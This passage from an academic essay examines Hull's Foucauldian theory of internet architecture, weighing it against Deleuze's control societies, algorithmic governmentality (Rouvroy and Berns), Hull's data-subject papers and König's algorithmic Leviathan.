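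The best reply is that law affects people through design. Meta's free option existed from November 2024, but if BEUC is right, the order and wording of the screens led users to overlook it. Foucault's governmentality covers laws and economic ideas as well as buildings, so Hull does not need architecture to act alone. But if architecture is one part of a larger arrangement, he needs evidence that it adds something to the other parts. It would help to compare users who live under the same law but see different designs, and users who see the same design under different laws. If people's attitudes varied with the law but not with the design, Hull's emphasis on architecture would be a mistake.

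### Users who resist or organise

Users also resist. Hull describes teenagers who write posts that their friends and parents will read differently, or who deactivate their accounts when certain people are likely to be looking. Public anger forced Facebook to withdraw its Beacon feature. Other users act together, and *Reversing Data Politics* (van der Velden and Milan, 2018) introduces a collection of research on such "data activism". We would expect less of this resistance if portals turned people into isolated consumers.

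Hull replies with Foucault's view that power and resistance always occur together. He suggests that the privacy paradox, in which people say they value privacy but give it away, may be a "besieged form of resistance". This explains why people protest, but it makes the theory hard to test. If giving data away shows the power of the norm and complaining about it shows resistance, almost any behaviour fits the theory.

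Protesters' demands are more informative than whether they protest. The Indian debate offers a small test. Gurumurthy and Chami read the 23 rebuttals that organisations and individuals sent to TRAI in the second round, and sixteen opposed price differences based on content. As Hull would predict, the most prominent opponent, Save the Internet, largely shared its adversaries' market view, and its template email from April 2015 said that internet services needed no new regulatory framework. But eleven of the opponents wanted universal access through public provision, even for people who could not pay, and two said that internet infrastructure should be a commons. These were organised groups, not ordinary users, and India was at an early stage of getting online. It would be evidence for Hull if such demands became rarer as people spent more years on the platforms, but persisted where people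 did not.

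## Discipline or control: Hull's argument and the debate on algorithmic governance

In 1990 the philosopher Gilles Deleuze used the word "modulation" for the kind of power he thought was replacing discipline. Hull gives the same name to his second model of internet governance, yet he classes both modulation and portals as disciplinary power. This may be only a difference in vocabulary, since Hull uses the word for traffic shaping, but it could also be a problem for his argument. Foucault described discipline as training people until they supervise themselves, and Hull needs some similar process to explain how a network's design shapes the kind of people its users become.

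### Deleuze's control societies

In *Postscript on the Societies of Control*, Deleuze (1990) describes disciplinary societies as a series of enclosed places, each with its own rules. A person went from the family to the school, then to the barracks and the factory, and perhaps to the hospital or the prison, starting again each time. Deleuze thought these institutions were in crisis and that control societies were replacing them. A control society steers people by continuous adjustment in open networks, and people never finish anything. Training goes on throughout working life, and continuous assessment replaces the examination.

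Deleuze compares an enclosed institution to a mould, which fixes the shape of whatever goes into it. Control works by modulation, like a "self-deforming cast" that changes from one moment to the next. His main example is pay. The factory kept wages steady and as low as possible, while the corporation keeps changing each salary through challenges and contests, which set colleagues against one another.

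The two societies also identify people differently. A disciplinary institution uses a signature, which stands for the individual, and a number, which marks that individual's place in a mass. A control society relies on a password, a code that grants or refuses access to information. The system can use separate pieces of data about someone and ignore the rest, so Deleuze writes of "dividuals", people it can divide. He saw an early example in medicine that identifies people at risk before they are ill, with no doctor or patient involved.

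Deleuze takes another example from his co-author Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where people leave their flat, street or neighbourhood by using an electronic card that raises a barrier. The card might be rejected on a certain day or between certain hours. For Deleuze, the barrier matters less than the computer that tracks everyone's position.

### Which label fits the internet?

Much of what happens online fits Deleuze's description. A social media company doesn't confine its users to one place, and it can change what each of them sees from one minute to the next. The portal model fits his description better than the modulation model does, even though "modulation" is Deleuze's word. An internet provider that sells priority only sorts data into a few classes, whereas a portal's personalised feed can respond to every click.

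Brusseau illustrates Deleuze's distinction with the prison and the electronic ankle bracelet of home arrest. Prison walls confine a convict to one place, while control works by "mapping and channelling our movements". But Foucault had already described architecture as channelling people's circulation, so channelling alone can't distinguish control from discipline. Platforms also do much of what the Panopticon was supposed to do. They observe people, keep a record of each and encourage norms, such as having many followers. The anxious Facebook user in Hull's 2015 paper disciplines herself even though nobody has enclosed her.

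Deleuze's essay also gives Hull unexpected support. Deleuze remarks that many young people "strangely boast of being 'motivated'" and ask for more apprenticeships and training, much like Foucault's entrepreneur of himself. Control therefore seems to form subjects too, and Hull could drop the word "disciplinary" and keep his conclusion. However, he would then need another explanation of how control forms subjects, because Deleuze says little about how these young people became motivated. Deleuze also thought that machines express a form of society without determining it, and he traced the move to computers to a change in capitalism. On that view, network architecture would be more a symptom of market norms than their source.

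Foucault rejected the idea that one kind of power replaces another, which the choice between discipline and control assumes. In his 1978 lectures, he described sovereignty, discipline and government as a triangle instead of successive stages. Even Deleuze, who did write of succession, allowed that methods from the older societies of sovereignty might return in modified form. An offender under home arrest experiences several kinds of power at once: a judge passes the sentence, the curfew trains him to keep a timetable, and a computer tracks his position. Similarly, Facebook can ban an account for breaking its rules, users tidy their profiles because others may look, and the feed keeps adjusting.

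The view that discipline and control coexist is the most plausible, but it makes Hull's classification less informative. If most systems mix several kinds of power, calling portals disciplinary may mean only that they contain some discipline. The labels are more useful when they lead to different predictions, such as about what would happen if a platform stopped showing follower counts. If users soon lost interest in promoting themselves, the display had merely been steering them. If they kept promoting themselves, there and elsewhere, they had probably absorbed the norm, as Hull's theory requires.

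### Incentives, design and framing

In *Beyond "Points of Control"*, Badouard, Mabi and Sire (2016) describe three ways companies lead people's conduct online. They draw on Foucault's idea of governmentality and illustrate it with cases from their doctoral fieldwork.

Google uses incentives to steer webmasters. It publishes advice on building pages that its search engine will rank well, and it may punish or ban sites that ignore the advice. Following it does not guarantee traffic, and webmasters can only guess at much of how the ranking algorithm works. Those who want visitors therefore adjust their topics, links, text and loading speed in advance. Badouard and colleagues cite the media scholar Theo Röhle, who calls this a "disciplinary regime". The description fits better here than it does for traffic shaping, because webmasters know that Google is judging them but they cannot see how. Google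 also asks them to report other sites for spam.

Companies can also lead people by building limits into a tool's design. When Badouard and colleagues wrote, Twitter limited messages to 140 characters. WordPress, a program for publishing websites, gives all its users the same way of organising content. Users who can code can change WordPress, so its limits constrain them less than other users.

Framing fixes the whole environment in which people use their software, as Apple does on the iPhone. Apple's guidelines for developers listed 141 reasons for rejecting an app. Apple also told developers to minimise settings and, where possible, to let users pick from a list instead of typing. Badouard and colleagues conclude that Apple sees the user as an "active consumer", who chooses among options but produces little. This supports Hull's claim that the architecture favours consumption, though the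 evidence concerns Apple's instructions and not their effect on iPhone users.

The typology doesn't match Hull's models one to one, since the owner of a portal can use all three methods. It also distinguishes people who must learn a company's norms from people who don't need to. Webmasters have to study Google's advice, but an iPhone owner can use the phone for years without knowing that Apple has guidelines. Google's discipline may therefore encourage enterprise mostly in people who already have something to sell. Badouard and colleagues end by citing Deleuze on the shift from discipline to control, although they call Google's regime disciplinary. The two descriptions are compatible if both kinds of power operate at once.

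### Governing profiles instead of subjects

In algorithmic governance, automated systems steer behaviour by collecting data, classifying people and adjusting what they are offered or allowed. Rouvroy and Berns (2013) argue in *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation* that such systems can govern people without forming them into subjects.

They divide the process into three stages. Governments and companies first store traces of behaviour, such as a purchase or a journey, often with no specific use in mind. Each trace means little by itself, so people give it up easily. Software then searches the traces for correlations without a prior hypothesis. Finally, an organisation matches someone to a profile and acts on what the profile predicts. It may change the person's surroundings to make disobedience less likely without forbidding it.

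Rouvroy and Berns give the example of a traveller who wants to fly from Brussels to Pisa in three days' time. An airline's website offers a ticket for €180. The traveller finds nothing cheaper elsewhere and comes back half an hour later, when the price has risen to €230. The site has used the search history and departure date to classify this person as a "captive traveller", who needs the ticket and will pay more. The rising price prompts the traveller to buy at once, although the ticket would still cost €180 on another computer. Rouvroy and Berns offer this as an illustration and do not measure how often airlines do it.

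In their view, the airline makes the sale by provoking a reflex before the traveller has time to form a considered wish. They conclude that algorithmic governmentality "produces no subjectification". It breaks people down into data and builds profiles that apply to many people, without anyone being asked to explain who they are or what they might become.

This conflicts with the step in Hull's argument from the design of a network to the subjects it produces, which depends on people absorbing a norm and judging themselves by it. Rouvroy and Berns could accept that architecture makes some conduct easier and that companies design it to sell things, but they deny that this kind of power needs people to judge themselves by a norm. They also doubt that there is a general norm to absorb, because data mining relates each case to a shifting set of correlations rather than comparing people with an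 average, as traditional statistics did.

Rouvroy and Berns therefore place algorithmic governmentality under what Foucault called security apparatuses, not under discipline. Law forbids and discipline prescribes, while security works on circumstances that already exist, limiting or regulating what happens. Its main purpose is to keep people, goods and air circulating. Traffic shaping would fit this description well, since it keeps data moving while slowing some of it.

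However, Rouvroy and Berns reject the idea of pure "desubjectification". They accept that people are still subjects with understanding and will, but think that power now reaches them mainly through their profiles. Internet users could still become entrepreneurs of themselves through school or work, but Hull's argument requires the architecture of the internet to contribute to this change.

The airline example also suggests that Rouvroy and Berns go too far. A traveller who discovers the trick may feel foolish for having paid too much and compare prices on two devices next time. The airline has unintentionally taught them a small lesson in being a good consumer. People also notice some results of profiling, such as a refused loan or an oddly apt advertisement, and may change their behaviour. Hull's theory is much more convincing where people can see that a system is judging them.

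Profiling could also weaken civil society without spreading market norms. Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche, in *On phantom publics, clusters, and collectives*, study digital border controls, including software that sorts people into clusters by risk. Unlike members of a trade union, who know what they have in common and can make demands together, members of a cluster may not know that it exists. In response, Petersmann and Van Den Meerssche hope for experimental groups that remain hard for the systems to read, rather than a return to the autonomous individual of liberal theory.

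### The death of the data subject

Hull took up related ideas in *The Death of the Data Subject* (2021), between posting his paper on architecture as a preprint and publishing it in a journal. He argues there that companies treat the people behind their data as legal subjects only when it suits them.

One of Hull's examples is a lawsuit over Facebook's photo tagging. An Illinois law requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data, such as fingerprints or face scans, and lets individuals sue. Facebook's software measured the faces in uploaded photos and compared them with stored templates to suggest whom to tag. Facebook argued that the users who sued had suffered no concrete injury. It also denied that its software depended on human facial features, because the software had learned for itself how to tell faces apart. A federal appeals court let the users sue as a group,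 and Facebook then settled for $550 million. But a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder to sue in federal court over information a company holds but has not shared, and Hull thinks Facebook's kind of defence is now more likely to succeed.

In its terms of service, the same company relies on the user being a stable, responsible person who can make a binding decision. Users who click to accept may commit themselves to private arbitration and give up the chance to sue as a group. Hull complains that the law recognises users when they owe the company something but often fails to recognise them when the company has harmed them.

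He doubts that any such stable person exists in the data. A profile changes whenever the user acts or when other people's actions alter the assessment. Google's advertising servers may therefore classify someone differently in a few minutes even if that person does nothing. Hull writes that the data subject is "reconstituted at every moment", which is close to Deleuze's self-deforming cast. He adds that companies do this to get the data subject to buy or share something, not to know that subject.

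Hull nevertheless gives subjectification a role. Companies present personalisation as a service to a unique individual, but they may sort people by traits that have little to do with how those people see themselves. Music services, for instance, distinguish listeners partly by how much time they spend on the site. A company may also recommend whatever earns it the most. Hull argues that the feeling of getting special attention distracts users from how the company shapes their choices.

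Hull's two papers can therefore be combined with Rouvroy and Berns's theory. Companies encourage users to see themselves as individuals making choices, partly because this makes their consent look genuine. That consent gives companies the data for profiles that take little account of those choices. But if much of a portal's influence comes from these profiles, it could continue to influence people who had never come to think like consumers, which weakens the 2022 argument in one respect.

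Hull also gives more weight to resignation, which could explain users' behaviour even if their values have not changed. He writes that users know the game is rigged and give up, and that companies then cite their behaviour as proof that they do not value privacy.

In *The Death of the Data Subject*, Hull also observes that people have little choice but to use the internet, and that access providers and social networks are in effect monopolies. He refers readers to *Infrastructure, Modulation, Portal* for more on "monopoly and subjectification". This suggests that he thinks subjectification depends partly on monopoly and not on design alone, since users who can't go elsewhere have more reason to adapt.

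Stronger consent rights would do little about this imbalance of power. Hull suggests other options, including bans on some uses of data, antitrust law and audits of algorithms. In *Translating Privacy for Data Subjects*, Hull argues that individual rights also fall short because privacy law inherits a concern with legal persons, while the present threats come from treating people as statistical populations.

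### Algorithms and Hobbes's Leviathan

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people can escape a war of all against all only by submitting to a sovereign with the final say. König (2019), in *Dissecting the Algorithmic Leviathan*, compares algorithmic governance to this sovereign. Both coordinate a complex society, but to do it well they need people to comply and stop contesting their decisions. If a city let software direct all its traffic, for example, journeys might become faster, but only if drivers followed its directions, even past a school where parents objected to the traffic. König concludes that such governance eliminates the political.

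Hull (2026), in *Erasing Agonism*, thinks the comparison with Hobbes understates the danger. "Agonism" means open struggle between political adversaries. Crawford (2016), in *Can an Algorithm Be Agonistic?*, explains that for the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, a working democracy depends on such struggle between different worldviews rather than on rational consensus. Hull accepts that algorithmic governance has something in common with Hobbes's scheme but argues that it suppresses contestation further. He defends Hobbes against the French philosopher Jacques Rancière, who in Hull's view reduces Hobbes to a theorist of consensus. Hobbes thought it important that laws be public and understandable, whereas algorithmic governance is notoriously opaque.

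Publicity matters because people who know a law can tell whether they have obeyed it and can argue about what it means. Someone whose post has dropped out of a feed may not know that there was a rule. Crawford makes a similar point about sites such as YouTube and Facebook, where algorithms pick clear "winners" from contests over information, and people can often see little of how those contests work.

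Hull's objection would be much weaker if companies published their rules and let outsiders check how they applied them. This transparency would do little to weaken König's objection, because even a fully transparent traffic system would need drivers to comply. Public rules also do not guarantee much room for dissent, since Hobbes's subjects may understand a law and still have to accept the sovereign's ruling on it. In practice, people can sometimes contest algorithmic governance, as Indian campaigners did when they successfully fought Free Basics through an ordinary public regulator.

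*Erasing Agonism* gives Hull a complaint that does not depend on whether portals turn people into entrepreneurs, because someone who has never accepted market norms may still be unable to challenge a ranking. The complaint is also easier to test than a change in how people see themselves, since researchers can check whether users can find out the rule behind a decision and appeal against it.

However, the emphasis on opacity makes it harder to call this power disciplinary. Bentham hid the inspector, but an inmate still had to know what counted as misbehaviour to avoid it. Webmasters can train themselves to suit Google, partly by guesswork, because they can start from published advice. A user who doesn't know that a system has judged her can't learn a norm from the judgement, even if it changes what she sees next.
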